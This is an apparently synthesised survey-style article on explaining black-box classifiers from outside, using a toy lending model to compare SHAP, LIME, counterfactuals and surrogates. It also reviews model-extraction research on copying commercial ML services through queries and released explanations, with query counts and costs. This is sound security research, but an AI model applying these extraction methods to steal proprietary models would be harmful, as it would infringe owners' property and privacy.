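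Duan and Ökten list four conditions and note that only this formula meets all four. The values must add up to the total, an input that never changes anything must get 0, two inputs that always contribute equally must get equal values, and the values for a sum of two games must be the sums of the separate values. These are reasonable rules for dividing credit, but the resulting values don't show how the inputs work. Our applicant's three values are identical, although x1 acts alone and x2 acts only through x3. Comparing two applicants is more informative. At (0.5, 1, −1) the values are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the contribution of x2 has changed sign although x2 is still 1.

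The exact calculation needs 2^d sets for d inputs, which is eight for the lender but more than a billion for 30 inputs. KernelSHAP instead estimates the values from a sample of sets. ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP*, the manual page of a package for the statistical language R, describes the procedure. The software draws a random set of inputs, gives every row of the background sample the applicant's values for those inputs, and averages the predictions. After repeating this for many sets, it fits a linear regression that predicts the averages from which inputs were in each set. The coefficients, which must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, estimate the Shapley values.

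By default, the Python library SHAP evaluates 2d + 2,048 sets, or 2,108 for 30 inputs. Each set requires a prediction for every applicant in the background sample, so with 100 applicants one explanation takes 210,800 queries. An example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* uses 455 background cases from a breast-cancer data set with 30 features, and the software prints a warning that this could be slow. At SHAP's default number of sets, explaining the prediction for each patient would take about 959,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues give Google's minimum price in 2016 as $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, one such explanation would have cost about $480, compared with $2.50 for one from LIME.

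An outsider can reduce the number of queries by using a single reference case, which SHAP's documentation suggests for larger problems. For the lender, the average applicant works. She was the worst baseline for changing one input at a time, but the Shapley formula also changes inputs together, and eight queries from her give the exact values. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP has by default kept only the ten strongest features, so when there are more inputs than that, a value of 0 may only mean that the input ranked below the top ten.

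For tabular data, the SHAP library's default model-agnostic method is now the *Permutation explainer*. It starts from a background case and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one by one in a random order, then repeats the walk in reverse order. From the average applicant to (0.5, 1, 1), the forward walk credits x1 with 0.5, x2 with 0 and x3 with 1. The reverse walk credits x3 with 0, x2 with 1 and x1 with 0.5. Each input's average is 0.5, which is exactly right. One pair of walks gives exact values if the model contains no interactions among three or more inputs, because each of any two inputs follows the other in one of the walks. SHAP's older interface makes ten pairs of walks by default, each with 2(d + 1) evaluations per background case. For 30 inputs and 100 background cases, that is 62,000 queries, less than a third of KernelSHAP's 210,800.

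Duan and Ökten propose a version of the Shapley value based on slopes. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With 1,000 random applicants and 30 inputs, an outsider who estimated the slopes by changing each input slightly would need 31,000 queries. The method ranks the inputs over all applicants and doesn't explain any one decision, so it can't replace Shapley values computed for a single decision. It gives the lender's inputs 60%, 20% and 20% of the total importance.

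### The nearest different decision

A refused applicant may care more about what would get her approved than about how her score breaks down. If she has x1 = −0.2 and x2 = x3 = 0, her score is −0.2. The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance raises x1 by just over 0.2 and leaves the other features unchanged.

The outsider can find this from labels alone. He first queries the model with the applicant's own values, then sets x1 to each end of its range. Setting x1 = 1 brings approval, so he halves the interval between −0.2 and 1 eight times. He then tries both ends of x2 and of x3, and all four are refused. The search takes 15 queries. A model with 30 inputs would need about 300 if every input could flip the decision.

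If she can't change x1, she could still raise x2 and x3 together to about 0.45 each, but this search misses that option and wrongly suggests that nothing will help. To find such combinations, the outsider has to search over pairs of inputs, and 30 inputs make 435 pairs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) points out that the coefficients that explain a prediction also give the most effective direction for changing it, so local slopes can guide the search. But for this applicant the slopes are (1, 0, 0), which would guide the outsider only to x1 and not to the combination of x2 and x3.

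The nearest input also depends on how much effort each change takes. If raising x1 by one unit took her five times as much effort as raising x2 or x3 by one unit, the total effort would be 1.00 for raising x1 and 0.89 for raising the other two, so raising x2 and x3 would be better. Liu and colleagues define a targeted attack as a search for the nearest input that the model assigns to another chosen class. An honest applicant and an attacker may therefore run the same search and differ only in whether the changes they make are real.

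Here are the costs of the methods so far, for a model with 30 inputs:

| Method | Settings | Queries | Finding for x2 in the lender's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 20 values, 100 applicants | 2,000 per input | Flat |
| Individual curves | The same | No extra queries | Lines that rise or fall with x3 |
| Accumulated local effects | 100 applicants | 200 per input | Flat |
| LIME | Library default | 5,000 per decision | A slope that depends on x3 |
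| KernelSHAP | Library default, 100 background cases | 210,800 per decision | Half of x2·x3 |
| Permutation SHAP | Library default, 100 background cases | 62,000 per decision | Half of x2·x3 |
| Counterfactual, one input at a time | Labels only | About 300 per decision | No flip for the applicant above |

### Surrogates

The outsider can train a surrogate on a batch of the black box's answers and study the surrogate instead of computing explanations one by one. The usual advice is to choose a simple model that people can read, such as a weighted sum or a shallow decision tree.

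Both choices fail on the lender's model. The product x2·x3 is uncorrelated with each of the three inputs, so the weighted sum that best fits the scores is x1 alone. The outsider has only rediscovered the lender's mistaken documentation, with its fidelity of 87.5%. A decision tree does no better. The standard training method repeatedly picks the single split that most reduces the error, and splitting on x2 alone doesn't reduce it at all. Given plenty of data, a shallow tree will keep splitting on x1 and end up with the same 87.5%. A million more queries wouldn't help, because the problem is the form of the surrogate.

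Now suppose the outsider has seen the individual curves and suspects an interaction. He adds the products of pairs to the weighted sum:

g = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b3·x3 + b12·x1·x2 + b13·x1·x3 + b23·x2·x3

He can determine the seven coefficients exactly with seven well-chosen score queries. At (0, 0, 0) the score is 0, so b0 = 0. At (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so b1 = 1 and b2 = b3 = 0. At (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) the score is 1, which b1 already accounts for, so b12 = b13 = 0. At (0, 1, 1) the score is also 1, which only b23 = 1 can account for, and this last coefficient completes the lender's formula.

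Seven equations will nearly always fit seven coefficients, even if the model has some other form, so he should make at least one more query as a check. At (1, 1, 1) his formula predicts 2, and the lender's model returns 2. For 30 inputs the same approach needs 466 queries, as many as testing every pair around one baseline took. A complete copy of such a model would therefore take less than a tenth of the queries used for one default LIME explanation, entirely because he guessed the right form.

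### Learning a classifier through queries

By then, security researchers had studied this sort of recovery for years. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who can send messages to a filter and see which ones it blocks. They assumed he knows which features the filter uses and starts with one blocked and one accepted message.

If the filter blocks a message when a weighted sum of numerical features exceeds a threshold, the outsider can recover the weights from labels alone, using the same one-input-at-a-time bisection that Quiring and colleagues describe. He starts with a blocked message and an accepted one, and changes the features of the first to match the second, one at a time, until the label flips. The last feature he changed must have a non-zero weight, and he uses it as his unit of measurement. He moves very close to the boundary, changes that feature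 by one unit to step back from the boundary, and measures the other features from there. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Lowd and Meek also found that an outsider can't learn some models from a practical number of queries. For example, a classifier with yes-or-no inputs might accept just two combinations, one of which the attacker already has. He can find the second only by a lucky guess or by trying every combination, and 30 inputs have more than a billion. Someone who could read the classifier's rule would see the second combination at once.

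Even for weighted sums, yes-or-no features make the task much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is then NP-complete. But if all changes to a message count equally, an attacker can find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning all the weights. Lowd and Meek tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with more than 250,000 features. According to their conference poster, attackers with a list of 1,000 English words did almost as well as those with 23,000. This is good evidence that an attacker can exploit a model he understands only partly.

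### Extraction from commercial services

Tramèr and colleagues aimed for a full copy. The services they examined in 2016 returned precise scores, which make the problem much easier. Logistic regression, for instance, computes a weighted sum plus a constant and converts it to a probability p. Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion, because

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + β

Each query then gives one linear equation, and d + 1 queries determine the d weights and the constant β. Across the two-class data sets, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input, including inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space.

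Decision trees don't give smooth equations, so the researchers used the score to identify leaves instead. Every leaf of a tree returns a fixed score, often with enough decimals to distinguish it from the others. In their example, an object of size 50 and colour red lands in one leaf, while sizes 0 and 100 land in two others. Bisection finds the splits at 40 and 60. The program then varies the colour and repeats the procedure from each new leaf until none remain.

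Many services also accepted queries with some inputs left blank. On BigML, a tree that reached a split on a missing input stopped and returned the score for that point, so the outsider could uncover the tree layer by layer from the top. This reduced the number of queries needed to copy a 318-leaf tree trained on tax data from 101,057 to 29,609. Incomplete queries also helped when several leaves shared a score. One tree trained on a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. A copy made with complete queries agreed with the tree on 86.4% of uniformly drawn inputs, while a copy made with incomplete queries agreed on 100%.

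They then tried the attacks on live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On BigML, they recovered every path of a 26-leaf tree that predicted credit risk with 1,150 queries. On Amazon, they copied a logistic regression for handwritten digits with 650 queries, which cost 7 cents, and one for income with 1,485 queries, which cost 15 cents. The researchers knew much about these targets in advance, but Amazon's documentation didn't fully explain how the service prepared the inputs. They therefore guessed, ran an extraction and kept the guesses that gave a matching copy.

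The Amazon case also shows that an owner could know less about its model's parameters than an outsider. Amazon let customers query the models they had trained but not download them. A lender using the service would have been responsible for a model whose parameters it couldn't see, while an outsider could have obtained a working set of them for 15 cents. The lender did have the training data, however. The researchers acted as both customer and outsider, so the experiment doesn't show how many real customers knew their models well.

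If a service returns only labels, an outsider can still copy many models but needs many more queries. Tramèr and colleagues mostly did this by retraining in rounds. They queried some random inputs, trained a surrogate, queried new inputs where the surrogate was least certain, and trained again. For neural networks, choosing inputs this way was little better than choosing them at random. The table shows the average number of queries and the resulting agreement between the surrogate and the original model.

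| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41, exact | 827 for over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260, exact | 26,000 for over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 for over 99.9% | 108,200 for about 99% |

These models were small, and Tramèr and colleagues did not test ensembles such as random forests, which combine the answers of many trees. They suspected that ensembles would resist extraction better. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the results to lenders, because a score that combines values from the leaves of hundreds of trees no longer identifies one path.

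Later researchers have extended extraction to many more kinds of model, including image generators, models that combine pictures with text, and systems that learn by trial and error (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). Zhao, Li and colleagues also write that existing theory can't quantify the fundamental limits of extraction under different constraints. An owner therefore has no general formula for how many queries it would take to extract a particular model, and has to find out by trying. Guessing the model's form correctly still matters, and the 2026 *Cutpurse* experiments assume that the attacker has done so.

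### Experiments on the copy

Once the outsider has an accurate surrogate, his query budget no longer limits him. After 466 queries to a 30-input model made up of single inputs and pairwise products, he can use his own computer, without charge, to run the 32,000-query Sobol analysis, draw all the partial dependence curves and compute Shapley values for every applicant he can think of. He can also search exhaustively for counterfactuals, pair by pair. The owner's logs would contain only the 466 queries.

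Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries a copy saves in an experiment on privacy. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by querying it about 20,600 times per person, or some 800,000 times for all 40 people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues extracted the model with 41,216 queries, about a twentieth as many, and then reconstructed the faces from their copy. These faces looked the same as those from the real model. The copy's probabilities were off by only about one part in a thousand.

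With a worse copy, the outsider could mistake the copy's errors for findings about the lender's model. For example, if he drew individual curves from the linear surrogate of that model, every curve for x2 would be flat, however many times he repeated the experiment.

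## How much more does the outsider learn when the service releases explanations?

The outsider computed every explanation in the previous section himself. Some services release explanations with their predictions, partly in response to legal demands for transparency, and the outsider then gets more out of each query. Suppose the lender's service returns the gradient along with the score. At the average applicant the score is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0, 0), which settles b0, b1, b2 and b3 in the formula with products of pairs. At (1, 1, 1) all three slopes are 1, so

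b12 + b13 = 0, b12 + b23 = 1, b13 + b23 = 1

and the only solution is b12 = b13 = 0 and b23 = 1. Two queries have done the work of seven.

With 30 inputs, an outsider who is given gradients can learn from 30 queries what would otherwise take 466. One query is at the average applicant, and the other 29 each set a different input to 1. Estimating those 30 gradients from scores would take 31 queries each, or 930 in all, so an outsider without the release would do better to send the 466 plain queries.

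### The same attacker, with and without

Oksuz and colleagues call the value of an explanation to an attacker its marginal leakage, which they define as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here A is the attacker, o the prediction, e the explanation, K whatever the attacker already knows or has, and Q the query budget. M measures success, for instance by the surrogate's fidelity. Everything except e must stay the same. One can also fix the fidelity and count the queries saved, which is 436 in the example with 30 inputs.

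Few studies isolate how much explanations add. New attacks that use them often also change how queries are chosen, the surrogate's architecture or the training procedure, so an improvement over an older attack may not come from the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues found this problem in an attack that uses explanations to tell whether a person's record was in the training data. The attack did much better than earlier ones, but it still did so when the explanations were removed.

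They regard an attack by Yan and colleagues on image classifiers as a cleaner test, because it uses the same design to train the surrogate either on predictions alone or on predictions and attributions. Adding attributions raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two collections of simple grey images, and by up to 9.25 and 7.45 points on two collections of colour photographs. Even in a matched comparison, how much more the attributions leak depends heavily on the task.

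### Gradients

One gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. If f = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd, the slope for each input is its weight, whatever the applicant. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this to logistic regression, where dividing the gradient by p(1 − p) gives the weights, with p the predicted probability. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, one query that returns a probability and its gradient replaces 784 queries that return only the probability.

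Their main theorem concerns a neural network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ wi·max(Ai·x, 0)

Each of the h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, Ai·x, and passes it on only when it is positive. A unit is on when the input lies on one side of a flat boundary and off on the other. As long as no unit switches, the score is linear and the gradient stays the same. When the input crosses the boundary of unit i, the gradient changes by wi·Ai, apart from the sign.

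The outsider draws a random line through the input space and uses bisection to find where the gradient changes along it. Each change reveals the weights of one hidden unit, up to sign. About 2h further queries determine the signs, where h is the number of hidden units. The total is O(h log h) queries, which grows only slightly faster than h and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. With scores alone, the outsider would need a number of queries at least proportional to d·h, because the network has about that many parameters and each score is one number.

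The theorem assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues also show that the attack works without released gradients if the outsider estimates each gradient from about d scores, which takes O(d·h log h) queries. Outsiders can therefore extract networks that meet the assumption from scores alone, and releasing gradients reduces the number of queries by a factor of about d.

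For larger networks they had to rely on experiments. They compared surrogates trained to match both the target's gradients and its predictions with surrogates trained on predictions alone. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a surrogate for a small convolutional network (a type of neural network designed for images) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries. A surrogate trained on predictions alone needed 1,000 queries. Estimating 10 gradients from scores would have taken 7,850, so here too an outsider who isn't given gradients does better to train on predictions alone.

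Copying the same type of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two much deeper networks, the saving was only about tenfold. The saving also depended on guessing the architecture. Gradients helped very little when the researchers used one of these deep networks to copy the other, though they did help when the two networks swapped roles. These figures are based on accuracy on the true labels, so they don't measure fidelity.

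An outsider who has no suitable pictures to send can generate them. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) studies an attack that trains a surrogate together with a generator, a second network that turns random noise into pictures. The generator learns to produce pictures on which the surrogate and the target disagree, because the surrogate learns most from those. Improving the generator requires knowing how the disagreement changes when the picture changes, which depends on the target's gradient. The existing method estimated this change by sending a second, slightly altered copy of each picture. If the service releases gradients, the outsider can calculate the change exactly.

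This saved only one query in seven. Most of the benefit had to come from more accurate gradients, because the existing method measured the slope in a single random direction while each picture contained 3,072 numbers. On CIFAR-10, after 20 million queries, the surrogate reached 92.3% accuracy with released gradients and 80.6% without them, compared with 95.5% for the target. However, the existing method had reached 88.1% with the same number of queries in its developers' own experiments, so the true gain may be closer to 4 points than to 12.

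Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a later version of the study, the method with gradients reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while the method without them needed 20 million. At Google's minimum price in 2016, that is $1,250 instead of $10,000. The actual cost could be higher, because in the 2021 experiments Miura and colleagues restarted any run that was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, and a real attacker would have to pay for the failed runs too.

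On photographs of house numbers, gradients made no difference. Both methods reached 92.5% with 2 million queries, probably because the task was easy enough without help. The marginal leakage in this matched comparison was zero, even though the same explanation and the same attack gained so much on CIFAR-10.

Services often smooth gradients before releasing them, to make the resulting heat maps easier to read. Milli and colleagues found that surrogates learned practically as much from smoothed gradients as from raw ones. In the later version of *MEGEX*, smoothed gradients still helped on the easier datasets but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

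### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives the outsider a second labelled input for each query, and if it is the nearest one, it also shows where the boundary runs. For example, a refused applicant at (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a score of −0.25, and her nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance is about (−0.34, 0.59, 0.59). This answer refutes the lender's documentation, since it changes x2 and x3. The shortest route to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09 are roughly proportional to the slopes of the score at the counterfactual, which are 1, 0.59 and 0.59.

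If the model is a weighted sum, one nearest counterfactual reveals the whole decision rule, as long as the limits on the inputs don't constrain the counterfactual. The direction of the change gives the weights, and the counterfactual's position gives the threshold. Bisection with labels alone needed about 300 queries for 30 inputs.

Real services may return much less informative counterfactuals. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used DiCE, a popular tool that looks for varied counterfactuals as well as close ones. In one of their examples, DiCE returned a counterfactual far from the boundary: the model would place a woman with an income of at most $50,000 above that level if she had a doctorate and a capital gain of $33,703.

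Even so, their attack worked well. The outsider sends an input, adds both the input and its counterfactual to a training set with their opposite labels, and trains a surrogate on the result. The targets were neural networks trained on three sets of personal data. On Adult, a set of US census records, the surrogate's fidelity after 1,000 queries depended on the inputs the outsider could send:

| Outsider's knowledge of the data | Fidelity on Adult after 1,000 queries |
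|---|---|
| Has real records from the same source | 94–95% |
| Knows only how each feature is distributed on its own | About 93% |
| Knows only the possible values | 84–86% |

A surrogate trained on 8,059 real records, with predictions but no counterfactuals, reached only 81%. This baseline looks weak, so the large gap may overstate the extra leakage from counterfactuals. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and the baseline surrogate's accuracy was 76.06%, so it may have given nearly everyone the same answer. The same seems true for credit-card data from Taiwan, where about 78% of customers did not default and the baseline's accuracy was 77.86%. On the third dataset, the researchers raised the baseline's fidelity from 71% to 85% by trying several architectures, with no extra queries.

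Counterfactuals prevent this failure because each one has the opposite label, which balances the training set automatically. But an outsider with thousands of labelled records could balance them himself, for example by giving more weight to the rarer label. Aïvodji and colleagues convincingly show that 1,000 counterfactuals suffice for a good copy, but not how many ordinary queries a competent outsider would have needed.

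Training on counterfactuals can also put the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose x2 and x3 are 0, and the outsider queries a refused applicant with x1 = −0.8, whose nearest counterfactual has x1 = 0.01. A surrogate that puts its boundary midway between these two points, near −0.4, will approve applicants between −0.4 and 0, whom the lender refuses. In *DualCF* (2022), Wang, Qian and Miao solve this by also asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which here might have x1 = −0.01. The two counterfactuals lie on opposite sides of the true boundary, so a surrogate that separates them will be off by less than 0.01 there. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this attack is more efficient than training on one-sided counterfactuals.

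Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, also address this shift of the boundary. They prove that enough nearest counterfactuals can approximate any convex boundary. They also guarantee a certain fidelity for models whose scores change gradually, which excludes decision trees because their scores jump.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy trees exactly. The outsider starts with the whole input space as one box, queries its centre, and asks for the nearest counterfactual inside the box. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the model must have a split at x2 = 0.4. The outsider cuts the box there and repeats the procedure in both halves. When the service finds no counterfactual in a box, every input in it has the same label, so the box becomes a leaf of the copy. Once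 no boxes remain to search, the copy agrees with the model on every possible input.

The method also works on random forests, which the 2016 extraction experiments left out, because any forest's decisions can in principle be written as one large tree. This makes it more relevant to lenders than the attack on single trees. In the experiments, it recovered decision trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method, which relied on leaf identifiers. It was tested on forests with only one dataset, which had five inputs, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest. In the worst case, where a model splits each of 30 inputs once in a chessboard pattern, the method could take about 2.1 billion queries.

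All of this assumes that the service accepts any region the outsider names, returns the nearest counterfactual within it, and correctly reports when there is none. The last requirement matters most, since no number of ordinary queries can prove that a region contains no exceptions. *Cutpurse* notes that deployed services rarely offer anything like this. In the experiments, an optimisation program computed the answers from the target model's full structure, which a real outsider would not have access to.

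Khouna and colleagues also ran the two older attacks with exact nearest counterfactuals and with counterfactuals from DiCE. The surrogates learned more from DiCE's. The researchers attribute this to DiCE's counterfactuals being spread more widely and not all lying along the boundary. A counterfactual's usefulness therefore depends on the attack, and the exact ones were best only for the attack designed around them.

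### Attributions

Feature attributions are the explanations a refused applicant is most likely to see. In 2024, Oksuz and colleagues published Autolycus, an attack that uses them to choose queries. The attacker starts with a few known cases of each class and requests a LIME or SHAP explanation for each. The attacker then picks the three features with the largest attributions, creates new cases by raising or lowering each of these features, queries the new cases, and repeats the process until the query budget runs out. Finally, the attacker trains a surrogate on all the answers. For a logistic regression on breast-cancer data, 100 queries produced a close copy. Attributions for single pixels were useless for copying image classifiers.

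Exploring the inputs that matter most seems a natural strategy for an outsider, but Autolycus combined it with other ingredients, so its success didn't show which of them helped. *Cutpurse*, a 2026 preprint by Magara, Zhang and colleagues, examined the ingredients separately. It is the most careful measurement of marginal leakage discussed here.

Autolycus takes two things from an explanation. The first is a ranking of the inputs by importance, which both LIME and SHAP provide. The second comes from LIME, which by default sorts each numerical input into four bins, so its explanation also gives the edges of the bin that the applicant's value falls into. In the lender's case, an explanation might attribute some of the score to "x2 above 0.5". Autolycus uses these edges to choose new queries, setting the input just beyond the edge rather than just beyond the applicant's present value.

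The tests covered all 30 combinations of six tabular datasets and five model families: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small breast-cancer dataset. For the tests of rankings and edges, the researchers retrained each target on ten splits of the data. Within each split, the versions under comparison started from the same cases. The researchers also reported average fidelity over repeated trainings of the surrogate, whereas the original evaluation had reported only the best surrogate.

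To test the rankings, the researchers replaced the three top-ranked inputs with three random ones. Over the 30 combinations, using SHAP's ranking instead of random inputs changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points on average (95% interval −1.77 to 1.35). LIME's ranking changed it by −0.64 points (−2.53 to 1.18). Neither average differs clearly from zero. Individual results ranged from a loss of 15.4 points to a gain of 9.8, and the researchers found no rule an attacker could use to decide in advance when to trust the ranking.

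The bin edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average, and by as much as 41 points for a logistic regression that recommends crops from soil and weather measurements. This is probably partly because the version without edges changed each input by one unit at a time, which covers very little of its range when an input runs into the hundreds.

However, the edges contain no information about the model. By default they are quartiles, the values that divide the background data into four equal groups. For the lender's x2, which is uniform between −1 and 1, they are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. They would be the same if the lender used a different formula. An outsider who has some idea of what applicants look like can work them out without querying the model.

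Magara and colleagues confirmed this for the 12 combinations in which the edges had clearly helped. They gave the attack either the service's edges or edges calculated from the outsider's own sample, which was a tenth of the data. The attack did 0.71 points worse on average with the service's edges, a difference within the range of chance. For the crop model, even edges calculated from one example per crop raised fidelity by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges.

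The average results of five versions of the attack show what this means for the service:

| Version of the attack | What it takes from the explanation | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, no edges | Nothing | 68.8% |
| Service withholds the edges | Ranking | 69.6% |
| Autolycus | Ranking and edges | 76.3% |
| Random inputs, own edges | Nothing | 76.8% |
| Cutpurse | Nothing | 80.1% |

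The marginal leakage is 7.5 points if we use the first row as the attacker without explanations, and about −0.5 if we use the fourth. The formula assumes the attacker stays the same, but a real attacker who loses access to explanations will look for a substitute. A study that doesn't let the attacker use one can overstate how much releasing explanations leaks.

The last row adds two search steps unrelated to explanations. Cutpurse combines known cases into new ones unlike those it already has, and it bisects between cases with different labels. On data with numerical inputs, it beat Autolycus by about 7 points, and by 16.3 points when the service withheld the edges. These differences reflect a better attack, as the researchers acknowledge, so they can't be counted as leakage in either direction.

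The result is limited to tests in which the outsider had realistic inputs to start from, received probabilities with the labels, and trained a surrogate of the same family as the target. Cutpurse did 2.5 points worse than Autolycus on the two datasets that contain only categories, such as the colour and smell of mushrooms, where quartiles are meaningless. The outsider also needs a varied sample. When the sample contained only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 handwritten digits, the service's edges did better than the outsider's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. The outsider's own edges still added about 20 points compared with using none.

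The experiments are also weak evidence about attributions in general, because Autolycus uses only the order of the attributions and discards their values. For a weighted sum, the Shapley value of input i is wi times the difference between the applicant's xi and the average xi. If the outsider requests SHAP explanations for two applicants who differ in every input, he can find every weight by dividing the change in each attribution by the change in that input. For a model with 30 inputs, two requests then replace 31 plain score queries. Yan and colleagues also used the values, training surrogates to reproduce the attributions, and found gains. Oksuz and colleagues report that in another study by Yan and colleagues, explanations the attacker derived himself preserved part of the advantage.

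### What the outsider can replace

The figures above come from different tasks, targets and baselines, so they don't show which type of explanation leaks most. It is more useful to compare how much effort an outsider would need to produce each type himself. The table does this for a model with 30 inputs, using results from the earlier sections.

| Released explanation | Cost of producing one without the release | What attackers have gained from it |
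|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 31 score queries | Large savings on simple models, less on deep networks, sometimes nothing |
| Nearest counterfactual | About 300 label queries, more if inputs must change together | Good copies from 1,000 requests, but no strong baseline |
| Proof that a region has no counterfactual | Impossible from queries alone | Exact copies of trees and forests |
| SHAP values | 62,000 score queries at the library's default | All the weights of a weighted sum; with other models, it depends on the attack |
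| Ranking of the inputs | The same, if it comes from SHAP | No average gain in Autolycus |
| LIME's default bin edges | None, given typical cases | Large gains on numerical data, which the outsider can reproduce |

A high query count in the middle column doesn't make an explanation valuable, since few attackers would make 62,000 queries to get a ranking that does no better than chance. The proof about a region is the only item an outsider can't obtain by making more queries, and the owner can produce it at any time. A lender with a random forest could run the same kind of optimisation program on its own model and learn, for any group of applicants it defines, whether the model makes any exceptions.

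## When is the outsider's picture wrong?

An outsider can calculate an explanation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For the applicant at (0.5, 1, 1), the Shapley value of x2 was 0.5. It is also 0.5 for an applicant at (0.5, −1, −1), because the product of x2 and x3 is 1 for both. But a higher x2 raises the score when x3 is 1 and lowers it when x3 is −1. Raising the second applicant's x2 from −1 to −0.5 would lower her score from 1.5 to 1, so an outsider who took the Shapley value to mean that a higher x2 is better would give her bad advice.

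The gradient, which takes four queries per applicant, distinguishes the two because it is (1, 1, 1) for the first and (1, −1, −1) for the second. The outsider could have found the right answer with these queries, but made a mistake by relying on the attribution.

### What an attribution can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score over a baseline, such as SHAP's background sample. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along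 a path from a baseline case to the applicant.

Suppose someone sees only the attributions and wants to know whether the score rises or falls as one input moves slightly away from the applicant's value. Any rule for reading the attributions has a worst-case success rate on rising models and another on falling models. According to the main theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 100%, which a coin toss already achieves. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the applicant.

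Two models with a single input, spread evenly between −1 and 1, show why:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 1 + 3x if x is below 0, and 1 − x otherwise

Both have an average score of 0 and give an applicant at x = 0.5 a score of 0.5. With only one input, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both cases. But f is rising at that point while g is falling. The attributions are equal because the steep part of g below 0, far from the applicant, brings g's average down to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can be built to combine any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution by adjusting it elsewhere.

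The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include at least one training record outside the small range around the applicant's value. The set of possible models must also include ones like g, which behave one way near the applicant and differently elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the direction.

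Tree-based models don't fit the second assumption as stated, because their scores are flat between splits. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for decision trees. It defines an explanation as informative if the candidate models that remain are less able, as a set, to fit arbitrary labels. By this definition, a SHAP explanation is informative if the candidates are decision trees of limited depth, but not if the trees can have any depth. The result covers one explanation at a time, so it doesn't limit what an outsider could learn from explanations of a thousand applicants.

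These are worst-case results, and attributions might still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising an input increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The experiments did not include tree-based models, so they are only indirect evidence about lenders that use such models.

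A Shapley value compares the applicant with the average and was never meant to predict the effect of a small change, but people use it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers analysing clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

### Asking the model directly

To find the correct answers for these experiments, the researchers made 20 copies of each case, moved the input being tested up or down by up to 10% of its range, and ran the model on the copies. An outsider could do the same. With ten inputs, this takes 200 queries per case, whereas the SHAP settings in the experiments on tables imply up to 50,000.

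Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a guarantee for direct queries. Suppose the score can't change faster than a known rate L, and the outsider wants to know whether moving one input by up to δ ever changes the score by at least ε. He tries n random values and reports an effect only if he sees one. He will never raise a false alarm, and he will detect a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

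With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. Checking ten inputs that may change together takes roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. If the number of queries kept growing at that pace, 30 inputs would need about two trillion queries.

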